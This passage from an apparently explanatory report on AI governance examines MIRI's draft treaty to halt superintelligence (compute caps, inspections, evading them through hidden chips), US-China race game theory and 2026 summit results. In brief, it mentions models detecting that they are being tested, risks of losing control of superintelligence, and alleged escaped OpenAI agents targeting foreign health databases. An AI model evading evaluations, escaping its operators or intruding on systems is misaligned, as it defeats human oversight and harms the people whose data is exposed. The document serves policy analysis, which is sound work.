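6. States must therefore regulate the development of AI now, before there is proof that it threatens human survival.

If this is correct, the convention would cover the duty to prevent extinction, because Article 4 requires states to keep AI activities consistent with their existing human rights obligations. The explanatory report says that exempt research must still comply with human rights law, so the research exemption would not remove that duty.

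The first two steps have good support. In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey had violated the right to life in a case about a methane explosion that killed 39 people at an Istanbul rubbish dump. The authorities had received an expert report on the danger two years before the explosion and had not done enough about it. But methane is a familiar hazard, and the report concerned one particular dump. In cases about violent crime, the same court asks whether the authorities knew or should have known of a "real and immediate" risk to life. A government could argue that extinction by AI is neither clearly real nor immediate.

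The precautionary principle is supposed to fill this gap, so the argument depends heavily on its fifth step, the most doubtful one. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact legal scope. It developed mainly in environmental law, and the United States has long resisted treating it as a binding rule. Even a court that accepted it for pollution would still have to extend it to software.

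A government could also cite precaution as a reason not to restrict AI. It might say that delaying AI would lead to more deaths by slowing medical research, or that stopping its own companies would let a less careful country build superintelligence first. Like the maximin rule that Arbel and colleagues favor, the precautionary principle is a clear guide only when one option has a much worse possible outcome than the others. A duty to regulate also leaves open how much regulation is enough, so either California's disclosure law or a ban might satisfy it.

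It would be hard to hold China and the United States, the two countries that matter most, to such a duty. China has signed but never ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN treaty protecting the right to life. The United States has ratified it, but declared that people cannot rely on it directly in American courts, and does not let them complain to the UN committee that monitors it. Lawyers could still argue that the right to life binds both countries as customary law, but they would have trouble finding a court with jurisdiction.

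Britain is a more promising place for a test case because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and Britain accepts the jurisdiction of the European Court of Human Rights. In 2024 that court ruled in favor of an association of older Swiss women who said their government was doing too little about climate change. The court relied on the right to private and family life and did not decide the claim about the right to life. An association could bring a similar case over AI, but any estimate of extinction risk is much less settled than the science of climate change. The association would also have to go through the British courts first. The Swiss women won eight years after they first petitioned their government in 2016.

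## A proposed treaty to halt superintelligence

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, published a draft treaty that would halt the development of superintelligence worldwide, possibly for decades. Unlike the Council of Europe's convention, the treaty would depend on inspections.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out fifteen articles in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* and explain which arms-control treaties they borrowed from. They concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet. An earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (If Anyone Builds It), opens with the admission that its writers are not policymakers or experts in international law.

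The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can test for that safely, and the Sanders and Casar bill has the same problem. The draft therefore adds a presumption that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorization is trying to build a superintelligence, so inspectors would only have to count the operations used in training.

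### The coalition and its caps on training

The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which other powers might join later. The Council would act only by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body of specialists would keep registers, coordinate inspections and adjust the limits, subject to a veto by either Council member. In an emergency, its director-general could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips and which China claims as its own, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

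| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Advance report with code and data; written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site; approved methods only |
| More than 10^24 operations | Ban, with possible exceptions for safe uses such as medical technology |
| More than 10^23 operations of further training on a model older than the agreement | Ban |

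The main cap is a tenth of the EU's 10^25 threshold, and training the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier calculation took 36 times the cap. Its owner could keep offering the model to customers but could train it on only about 42 billion more tokens, compared with the original 15 trillion. Scher and colleagues set the cap low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because they wanted a safety margin in case algorithms improve.

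### How long it takes to cross a cap

The drafters measure computing power in H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. They assume each one performs about 9.89 × 10^14 useful operations per second during training.

time = training operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second)

For 16 chips and the cap of 10^24:

10^24 ÷ (16 × 9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or two years

| H100 chips | Time to 10^22 operations | Time to 10^24 operations |
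|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days |
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours |

This is why the draft lets people keep up to 16 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) without monitoring. Any larger cluster would have to be in a declared facility.

Better algorithms would undermine this limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model with a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. Suppose a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today is dangerous. Sixteen chips would need 731 days to train it now, but 244 days after one year of progress, 81 after two and 27 after three. To preserve the two-year delay, governments would have to lower the limit from 16 chips to five, then two, and after three years less than one. They would then have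 to monitor individual chips and, before long, home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary operations about sevenfold by itself.

The draft's figures are outdated in the same way. The drafters set the cap just below the training compute of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024 that took about 3 × 10^24 operations. After two years of threefold annual efficiency gains, a developer could match that model with about 3.3 × 10^23 operations, a third of the cap. If governments adopted the agreement now, they would probably need a lower cap.

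### One data center under the agreement

If a Texas company that runs a chatbot on 2,000 H100s used them for training instead, it would cross 10^22 operations in 84 minutes and 10^24 in about six days.

1. Within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, the United States registers the data center with the Technical Body, listing the location, number, type and connections of the chips, with serial numbers where available. It updates the register at least every 90 days. The company still owns the chips, and they can stay in Texas if the building is secure enough.
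2. Inspectors, cameras and power meters check what the chips are doing. Training needs much faster connections between chips than answering users does, so the Technical Body may require slow cables. It can also rerun some of the company's declared work to see whether the results match. If it cannot verify how the chips are being used, the company has to switch them off.
3. The company wants to train a medical model with 5 × 10^22 operations, which takes seven hours. It first shows its code and data to the inspectors, and either the American or the Chinese inspectors can refuse.
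4. A technician reports that 500 chips the company listed as broken are running in a warehouse. Broken chips count as working ones until the Technical Body certifies their destruction, so moving them secretly is already a breach. They could cross 10^24 operations in 23 days.
5. China raises the matter. The United States has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain.
6. China finds the explanation unconvincing and requests a challenge inspection. If the Council agrees, the United States must open the warehouse within 24 hours. In the meantime, foreign officials may watch the site and search vehicles leaving it.
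7. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, order the company's chips to be given up, or call for sanctions.

These deadlines are short enough to catch 500 chips before they finish. They would be too long to catch 10,000 hidden chips, which need little more than a day, but Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find a data center that large.

The sixth step has a more serious flaw, because the Council acts by consensus and the United States or China could veto an inspection on its own territory. The drafters took challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. Adopting that rule would fix the problem, though both powers might then refuse to sign.

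If the United States vetoed the inspection, China could turn to Article XII, which allows "Protective Actions" against anyone credibly trying to build a superintelligence. These range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware. A state must normally try sanctions and diplomacy first, limit the harm to civilians, explain itself publicly and stop once the threat has gone. The Council reviews the action only afterwards, and the state that acted could apparently veto a finding against itself.

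The drafters reply that states would defend themselves anyway, and that written limits make force more predictable. But under the agreement, Americans would also be expected not to treat a limited Chinese strike on Texas as a provocation, which is hard to imagine. The agreement is also legally doubtful. The UN Charter permits self-defense "if an armed attack occurs", which many lawyers extend to imminent attacks but no further, and the Charter prevails over any conflicting treaty.

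### States that stay outside

Under general treaty law, the agreement could not bind a country that had not accepted it, yet a superintelligence built anywhere would defeat its purpose. To keep outsiders from building one, coalition members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines that make chips. This could work because only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips.

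MIRI also wants to reward countries for joining. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial work, and richer members would help poorer ones pay for monitoring. Countries that stayed out could face import bans on their AI services, and researchers who moved abroad to continue forbidden work would risk arrest. Chips wear out, so an outsider's supply would shrink, but its researchers could still find better algorithms that made the remaining chips more useful.

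A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment before leaving. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They mention stronger options, such as switches that would let China and the United States permanently disable each other's clusters, but leave them out of the draft.

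### Policing research

The calculation for 16 chips shows why the draft restricts research as well as training. Article VIII covers research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread across many small sites, and better AI chips. The Technical Body would review some of this research and ban the rest, and nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted unless it advanced general abilities.

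To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier models. Monitoring a few hundred people is feasible, but the wider field is much larger, with about 70,000 people attending the top AI conferences and millions having basic technical knowledge of AI.

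The draft treaty's restrictions on research threaten ordinary freedoms more than any other part of it. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the government can declare privately developed ideas secret. AI research is much harder to separate from harmless science than bomb design is, because a faster training method might improve both a translation program and a superintelligence. The drafters agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea and hope to keep the limits narrow, but they accept that the limits may have to be "somewhat broad within AI".

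Research limits may also miss the most dangerous discovery, because inspectors would have little to find if a few people were working on a different kind of AI with ordinary computers.

### Hidden chips and models that already exist

The drafters estimate that smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Just 1,000 of these chips, hidden in one place, could exceed the cap in 12 days. The draft gives states 120 days to register every cluster of more than 16 chips, but in an appendix the drafters predict that the search for the smallest clusters will take two years. Supply records, electricity use, satellite images and whistleblowers would all help, and the draft promises whistleblowers asylum. Together these methods make a large secret project risky to run, but they cannot rule out a small one.

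The draft would let companies keep running existing models because, in August 2025, they did not seem capable enough to contribute much to building a superintelligence. METR's estimate that AI has since sped up research at Anthropic makes this assumption doubtful. Even without training any models, a data center could run thousands of agents searching for better algorithms. Scher and colleagues foresaw this and warned that a later agreement would need more invasive checks on what models are doing. They considered those checks harder than detecting training, and perhaps impossible.

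### Abuse of power and lost benefits

A government that registers chips, approves training and questions researchers could use these powers against its critics. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but argue that the present course is worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. That is a good reason for some check on private developers, but a weaker defense of this system, since the officials who ran it in China would answer to no independent court.

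The agreement would also have a large economic cost. It would mean forgoing the benefits of more capable general models, and it would hurt the AI industry and financial markets and end the American lead. The drafters answer that governments accept no other technology with a 10% chance of killing everyone. But the value of a treaty depends on how much of that risk it removes. If it cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 6%, the benefit would be four percentage points, minus any added danger of war or of a rush to build superintelligence if the treaty collapsed. A four-point reduction would still justify very large sacrifices, though someone who put the original risk at 0.1% could reasonably refuse to make them.

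### Ending the halt

The agreement has no expiry date, and none of its articles sets a test for ending the halt. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions:

- researchers have solved problems in AI alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend) for years, and agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence;
- governments can prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous models;
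- a cautious, internationally monitored project is ready to do the work.

World leaders might also want answers to unemployment and the concentration of power. Because relaxing the limits requires consensus, either the United States or China could prolong the halt indefinitely.

A halt could also delay the research needed to end it, because scientists learn about alignment partly by experimenting on capable models. The drafters reject the usual alternative, a short pause in which AI systems do the alignment research. They consider it an irresponsible gamble because systems too weak to be dangerous may also be too weak to solve the problem. The Technical Body could approve larger training runs for safety work, and the length of the halt might depend on how readily it did so.

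### Two softer designs

Two proposals from March 2025 would let AI development continue further. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty that would stop a project only if evaluators find too much risk. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) combines much higher caps with legal liability. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement on Superintelligence.

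| | Scher and colleagues | Scholefield and colleagues | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training | 10^24 operations | None | 10^27 operations |
| What stops a project | Crossing the cap | A finding of unacceptable risk | Crossing a cap, or failure to get a license |
| Who decides | The United States and China | National AI safety institutes | National regulators, later with an international agency |

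Under the conditional treaty, AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, would set a compute threshold. Other treaty proposals set thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. The institutes would repeatedly test any model above the threshold during its development, with access to its inner workings. If they judged the risk unacceptable, the state would have to pause the project. In the Texas example, the company could train for weeks as long as its model kept passing the tests.

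This approach avoids halting harmless projects, but it depends on tests that Scholefield and colleagues call immature. Britain's institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe, and the results are even less reliable when models can detect that they are being tested. The treaty helps by requiring developers to convince the institutes that a model is safe, so doubt counts against a release. But an institute might get full access only to models from its own country, and China would then have to trust an American institute's assessment of an American model. China also had no single national institute in early 2025, because five organizations shared the role.

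Aguirre proposes capping training at 10^27 operations and running a system at 10^20 operations per second, roughly the output of 100,000 H100s. The Texas data center would need 16 years to reach the training cap. Security features built into the chips would enforce both limits. A chip could block connections to unapproved chips, or stop working unless it regularly received a new permission. If a larger model produced training material for a smaller one, the smaller model's total would include the computation used for the larger model. California's SB 53 does not clearly count that computation.

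Below the caps, the proposal would rely heavily on liability. Developers would be strictly liable for harm from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. Ordinary fault-based rules would apply to systems that are weak, narrow or passive, and to those trained and run below a compute limit at least ten times lower than the caps. The compute exception could be a mistake, because if the limit were 10^26 operations, many of the Claude models that Kaplan described might qualify, even those at the frontier. A separate licensing system based on ability would still cover them, and regulators would have to approve the most capable autonomous models before training.

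Aguirre admits that cheaper hardware and better algorithms would weaken the caps, and that people would object to the monitoring on privacy grounds. Of the three plans, this one still has the easiest first steps, because the United States could impose a pause and clarify liability before any treaty existed.

### Today's chatbots under the three designs

None of the designs would ban the chatbots people use now. Scher and colleagues' proposal would freeze them near their present abilities and impose no duties concerning deepfakes, suicide or false voting information. People could still use Grok to undress others in photographs unless another law prevented it. A developer could still repair a faulty model. It could train the 400-billion-parameter model on about four billion more tokens before needing permission from American and Chinese inspectors, which is probably enough to teach a chatbot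 to refuse certain requests.

Scholefield and colleagues leave out harms to jobs, the environment and global equality, but they count fake content, bias and unreliable answers among the risks of advanced AI. Their auditors could therefore examine whether a model gives voters wrong deadlines, but they would be much less likely to pause a project over it. An image generator below the threshold would not be audited at all.

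Aguirre's proposal does the most to address present harms. Depending on the risk and the use, even a model strong in only one of the three qualities might need an approved safety case (a documented argument that it is safe enough) before release. Aguirre also wants AI assistants to owe their users a duty of loyalty, as lawyers do to their clients. Adam Raine's parents, who allege that ChatGPT cut their son off from his family, could have cited such a duty. But strict liability would not have helped them if a court had classed ChatGPT as passive on the grounds that it only talked to Adam.

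## Rivalry between the United States and China

MIRI's draft treaty would need the consent of both the United States and China, and many people think consenting would be too risky for either country. They argue that whichever country builds superintelligence first will dominate the other, so each must race even if it knows the race is dangerous. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when this argument holds.

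### Two versions of the race

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, built a simple model for the research organization RAND. Two countries each choose either to hold back, developing artificial general intelligence carefully, or to race, neglecting safety. One of them will develop it first. Their chances are equal if they make the same choice, but a country that holds back while its rival races is less likely to be first. If either country races, both bear the expected harm of a catastrophe.

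Suppose coming first is worth 100 points and coming second is worth 20. A careful country would have a 20% chance of beating a racing one, and both governments count the danger as a loss of 10 points.

Both hold back: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60 each

One races alone: 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 − 10 = 74

Its careful rival: 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 20 − 10 = 26

Both race: 60 − 10 = 50 each

The table gives the American result first and the Chinese result second.

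| Danger costs 10 points | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 60, 60 | 26, 74 |
| United States races | 74, 26 | 50, 50 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 74 by racing and 60 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 50 by racing and 26 by holding back. Racing is therefore better for the United States whatever China does, and the same is true for China. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both race and get 50 when both could have had 60 by holding back.

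Now suppose both governments come to believe that the danger costs 40 points.

| Danger costs 40 points | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 60, 60 | −4, 44 |
| United States races | 44, −4 | 20, 20 |

The United States now does better by holding back if China does, but it should still race if China races. This is an assurance game, in which each country holds back if it is sure enough that the other will.

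The dividing line is what a country gains by racing alone, before it counts the danger:

(0.5 − 0.2) × (100 − 20) = 24 points

The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the danger reduces their payoffs by less than 24 points, and in an assurance game if it reduces them by more.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the gloomier conclusion that rivalry drives every country towards the lowest level of safety it can get away with. Its formula measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. The formula leaves out catastrophes that hurt both countries, so a country that pauses alone can only become less secure. The conclusion is correct for governments that measure security this way, but it is not evidence that they should.

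### What turns one game into the other

Beliefs about the prize matter as much as beliefs about the danger. If coming second were worth 80 points, the gain from racing alone would fall to 0.3 × 20 = 6 points, and even a danger of 10 points would produce an assurance game. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) sort experts by these beliefs in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. Some expect the first country with superintelligence to overpower all others, which makes the prize enormous. Others expect humanity to lose control of superintelligence, which makes the danger enormous. A third group expects AI to take over much human work without changing the balance of power so drastically, which makes both the prize and the danger smaller.

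Verification can also change the game. Suppose inspectors have a 70% chance of discovering a secret race early enough for the other country to join in and restore even odds. With the danger at 10 points, a country that cheats can now expect:

0.3 × 74 + 0.7 × 50 = 57.2 points

That is less than the 60 points it gets by keeping the agreement, so the prisoner's dilemma has become an assurance game, though neither government has changed its mind about the danger. If inspectors caught only half of all cheats, cheating would earn 62 points and the agreement would fail.

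Even in an assurance game, a government needs some confidence in its rival. With the danger at 40 points and no inspections, holding back is the better choice only if the rival is at least 60% likely to do the same (24 ÷ 40). With the danger at 100 points, 24% is enough. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, therefore argue that verification need not be perfect. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1 and restraint alone 0, so a country should hold back if it is more than 11% sure that the other will too. They chose those numbers to illustrate the idea, and a government that fears for its survival may demand far more certainty.

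Abraham and colleagues assume that the rivals start level. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let one country start ahead and assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. In their winner-takes-all version, where both countries know fairly well what building superintelligence requires, level rivals that consider a catastrophe twice as bad as a safe victory is good will each pause if sure the other will. With the same valuation, a country whose lead is large enough to win 88% of the time when both make the same choice will pause whatever the follower does. The follower will keep racing even if the leader pauses, unless it considers a catastrophe at least 3.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. A larger lead can therefore break up an agreement that equal rivals would have kept.

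The short timelines that the AI Futures Project forecasts would make both safety research and international agreement harder. In a version of the RAND model with many rounds, careful development can earn more than racing while the countries wait for artificial general intelligence. If the danger takes away 10 points and the technology has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, careful development has to earn about 1.6 points more per round than racing to keep both countries from racing. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn 14 points more per round.

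The record of the past two years does not match these models, which all treat each government as a single decision-maker with a stable view of the danger.

### Chips and copied models

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022 but has changed its policy repeatedly. In April 2025 the Trump administration required licenses for the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. It relented that summer and in December agreed to allow sales of the more powerful H200. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, reports that the licensed chips were still not reaching Chinese buyers in September 2026. In November the administration tightened its restrictions again, just before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

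A government would be unlikely to let its rival buy H200 chips if it were convinced that a lead of a few months would determine who rules the world. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) take the loosening of US export controls as evidence that Washington has not consistently been racing. Commercial interests and the wider trade dispute explain much of the policy at least as well as any theory about superintelligence.

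Chip controls could support an agreement, because China might accept inspections in exchange for chips. So far the two governments have not made such a bargain. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* describes Beijing as keen to prevent new export controls. In May the governments set up a Board of Trade, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* notes that it appears to cover only "non-sensitive goods", which would leave advanced chips and AI out of the bargaining.

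Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web. The method is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended it in July talks as a standard technique. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

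The American accusation weakens the country's own case for racing. If a follower can copy a leader's model cheaply, there is less to gain by coming first. That might not hold for a superintelligence that its owner never let outsiders use, since distillation requires access to the model's answers. The dispute also damages the trust that cooperation in an assurance game depends on, and gives American companies another reason to keep their best models secret.

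### What the two governments announced in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The May talks on AI ended with nothing signed. The later meetings produced several announcements, not all of which were confirmed by both governments.

| Meeting | Subject | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | A channel for AI incidents | Both governments |
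| Washington | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet by November | The White House |
| Washington | "Super intelligence" as the agreed term for AI | The White House |
| Shenzhen | "Joint guardrails" for AI | Trump, without details |
| Shenzhen | AI "always under human control" | China's official account |
| Shenzhen | Human involvement in military decisions made with AI | US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, on television |

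The evidence is strongest for the incident channel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that both governments announced it, along with faster work on military crisis communications. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, attributes the timetable for the dialogue to the White House. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer was modest about the results, saying there were "no specific new AI developments", according to Mills (2026) in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*.

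The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) also attributes the agreement on the term "super intelligence" to the White House. Because the Trump administration uses the term for all AI, officials could discuss only chatbots and still say they had discussed super intelligence. In Shenzhen, Trump said he and Xi were both very interested in superintelligence but did not define it.

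After returning from China, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement, and Udinmwen adds that neither side has explained how it would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). In November 2024, President Biden and Xi made a narrower commitment that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments put that commitment in writing, so each could cite it to the other.

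The leaders also disagree about regulation. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes Trump warning in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation. Xi's call for human control does little to constrain China as long as nobody can check whether it complies. After the May summit, a commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising and described the leaders as having moved AI into a more pragmatic strategic dialogue.

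### Wider efforts

The United Nations has tried to give governments a common account of the evidence. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarize AI research every year without recommending policies. It also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments and others. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members over American objections. A trusted panel could help turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, because governments that accept the same estimate of the danger are more likely to want the same restraint. But the panel can't inspect laboratories, and its mandate excludes military AI.

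The talks on autonomous weapons show how slowly formal negotiations can move. On November 21, 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules. The Science Diplomat reported that experts have two years to draft a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The conference works by consensus, so any member could still block the result. If talks on superintelligence had begun that day and moved at the same pace, they would reach this stage in 2039.

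Britain hopes to move faster through the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", to be negotiated during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. But G20 declarations do not bind members, and this one would need the support of the American government, which opposes global control of AI.

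### Present harms, accidents or superintelligence

Rivalry matters least for present harms. If China bans virtual partners for minors or the EU bans sexual deepfakes, no rival gets closer to superintelligence, so neither needs assurance that others will do the same. Governments therefore have little need for a treaty on these harms. Each can regulate the chatbots in its own market, and regulators can agree on technical matters, such as a common format for labeling AI images, without involving national leaders.

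Accidents are a better basis for agreement between the two governments, because both lose from a misunderstanding and neither has to stop building anything. California alleges that OpenAI's escaped agents targeted foreign government databases of health information. If such agents broke into a Chinese hospital network, officials in Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the US government. In a quick call, US officials could explain what had happened and help both sides stop the intrusion.

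The channel still has to work when relations are bad. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A government might also describe a deliberate cyberattack as an accident with an AI agent. The channel would be more useful if it carried technical evidence, such as the agents' logs, and not only assurances. Companies would have to hand over that evidence quickly, however, and California says OpenAI has not done so.

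An agreement on superintelligence could bring the largest benefit but is the hardest to reach. Both countries would have to give up an advantage they may consider decisive and let foreigners check that they had done so. Working together on AI accidents could help by showing each government how honestly the other reports its failures. But a country could report every accident and still race to build superintelligence, so accident reports would not be enough to verify compliance with an agreement.

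### Race, deter or cooperate

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing China to superintelligence. He argued that the United States should build "a healthy lead" and then spend part of it on safety. Once China saw that it could not win, Washington would offer it a deal that included safety rules and a share of the benefits. Katzke and Futerman show why a government that fears superintelligence might still race to build it. Suppose Washington sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build its own.

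Rendall and colleagues question several steps in Aschenbrenner's plan. They argue that China might attack before the United States got far enough ahead, and that an American government that controlled a superintelligence might use it against its own citizens. They also doubt that the present administration would use its lead to improve safety. Katzke and Futerman add that a decisive advantage requires AI to improve very suddenly, which would leave people the least time to learn to control it. Another problem is that, in the example from Roussel and colleagues, the follower has the strongest reason to keep racing just when the leader wants to slow down.

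In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose deterrence. If one country tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and escalating to bombing data centers if necessary. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In the payoff tables, sabotage removes the gain from racing alone, as inspection does. It has the advantage of requiring no treaty or trust between the countries.

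States that rely on the threat of sabotage to deter their rivals need to see what those rivals are doing, and without a treaty's inspectors they would have to depend on spies. A missile launch is obvious, but a model that has begun to improve its successors may look like any other software running in a data center. Critics also doubt that cyberattacks could stop a large project for long. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over activity that looks harmless, though they think an obvious intelligence explosion might change that. Deterrence is therefore least reliable early on, when sabotage would be safest.

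Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, disputes that there is a race to win. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors." They agree that China is not obviously talking or behaving as though it were racing, and point out that neither country has imposed the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. If this is right, some of the rivalry comes from mistaken beliefs, which talks could correct without either side giving up much. But China could start racing if it concluded that the United States was doing so.

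The evidence on whether China is racing to build superintelligence is mixed, however. In 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a plan to work towards superintelligence, with investments of more than $53 billion. Alibaba's plan does not show that China's government has the same goal, but Beijing could adopt it quickly. The government has not shown that it is racing, though that does not prove that it isn't.

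*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the United States more resilient to whatever effects advanced AI has, without trying to win the AI race or slow it. This strategy does not depend on knowing China's intentions, and it resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's approach to AI in general. It would help against an enemy's cyberattacks or drones, but much less against a superintelligence that nobody controlled.

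### Missiles and germs

Enemies have cooperated successfully when they could count what they had promised to give up. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, and they destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. Inspectors watched the destruction, visited bases at short notice and monitored the gates of a missile plant in each country for 13 years. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. Verification made a large reduction possible between governments that deeply distrusted each other, though it did not prevent every violation.

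The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 illustrates why a shared danger is not enough to make rivals restrain themselves, although Abraham and colleagues cite it as an example of such restraint. The convention did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons program. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the convention gave foreigners no right to investigate. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the truth only in 1992.

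Katzke and Futerman draw on research that explains the difference. Inspections have to prove that a country is complying without exposing its other secrets. This is easiest when the forbidden activity looks different from civilian work and is not closely tied to the rest of the economy. Missiles fit that description, but a laboratory that makes biological weapons may have much the same equipment as one that makes vaccines. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because it feared they would expose commercial and defense secrets.

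Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be more like a missile program, since it would need the very largest data centers and would have no part in the civilian economy until it succeeded. They wrote this in 2024 and acknowledged that better algorithms or training spread over many sites could change it, which has partly happened. Anthropic has advanced the frontier with some models below California's compute threshold, and companies now use the same coding agents to build ordinary software and to do AI research. Forbidden work is becoming harder to distinguish from permitted work, which is a reason to negotiate inspections soon.

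### China as an argument against regulation at home

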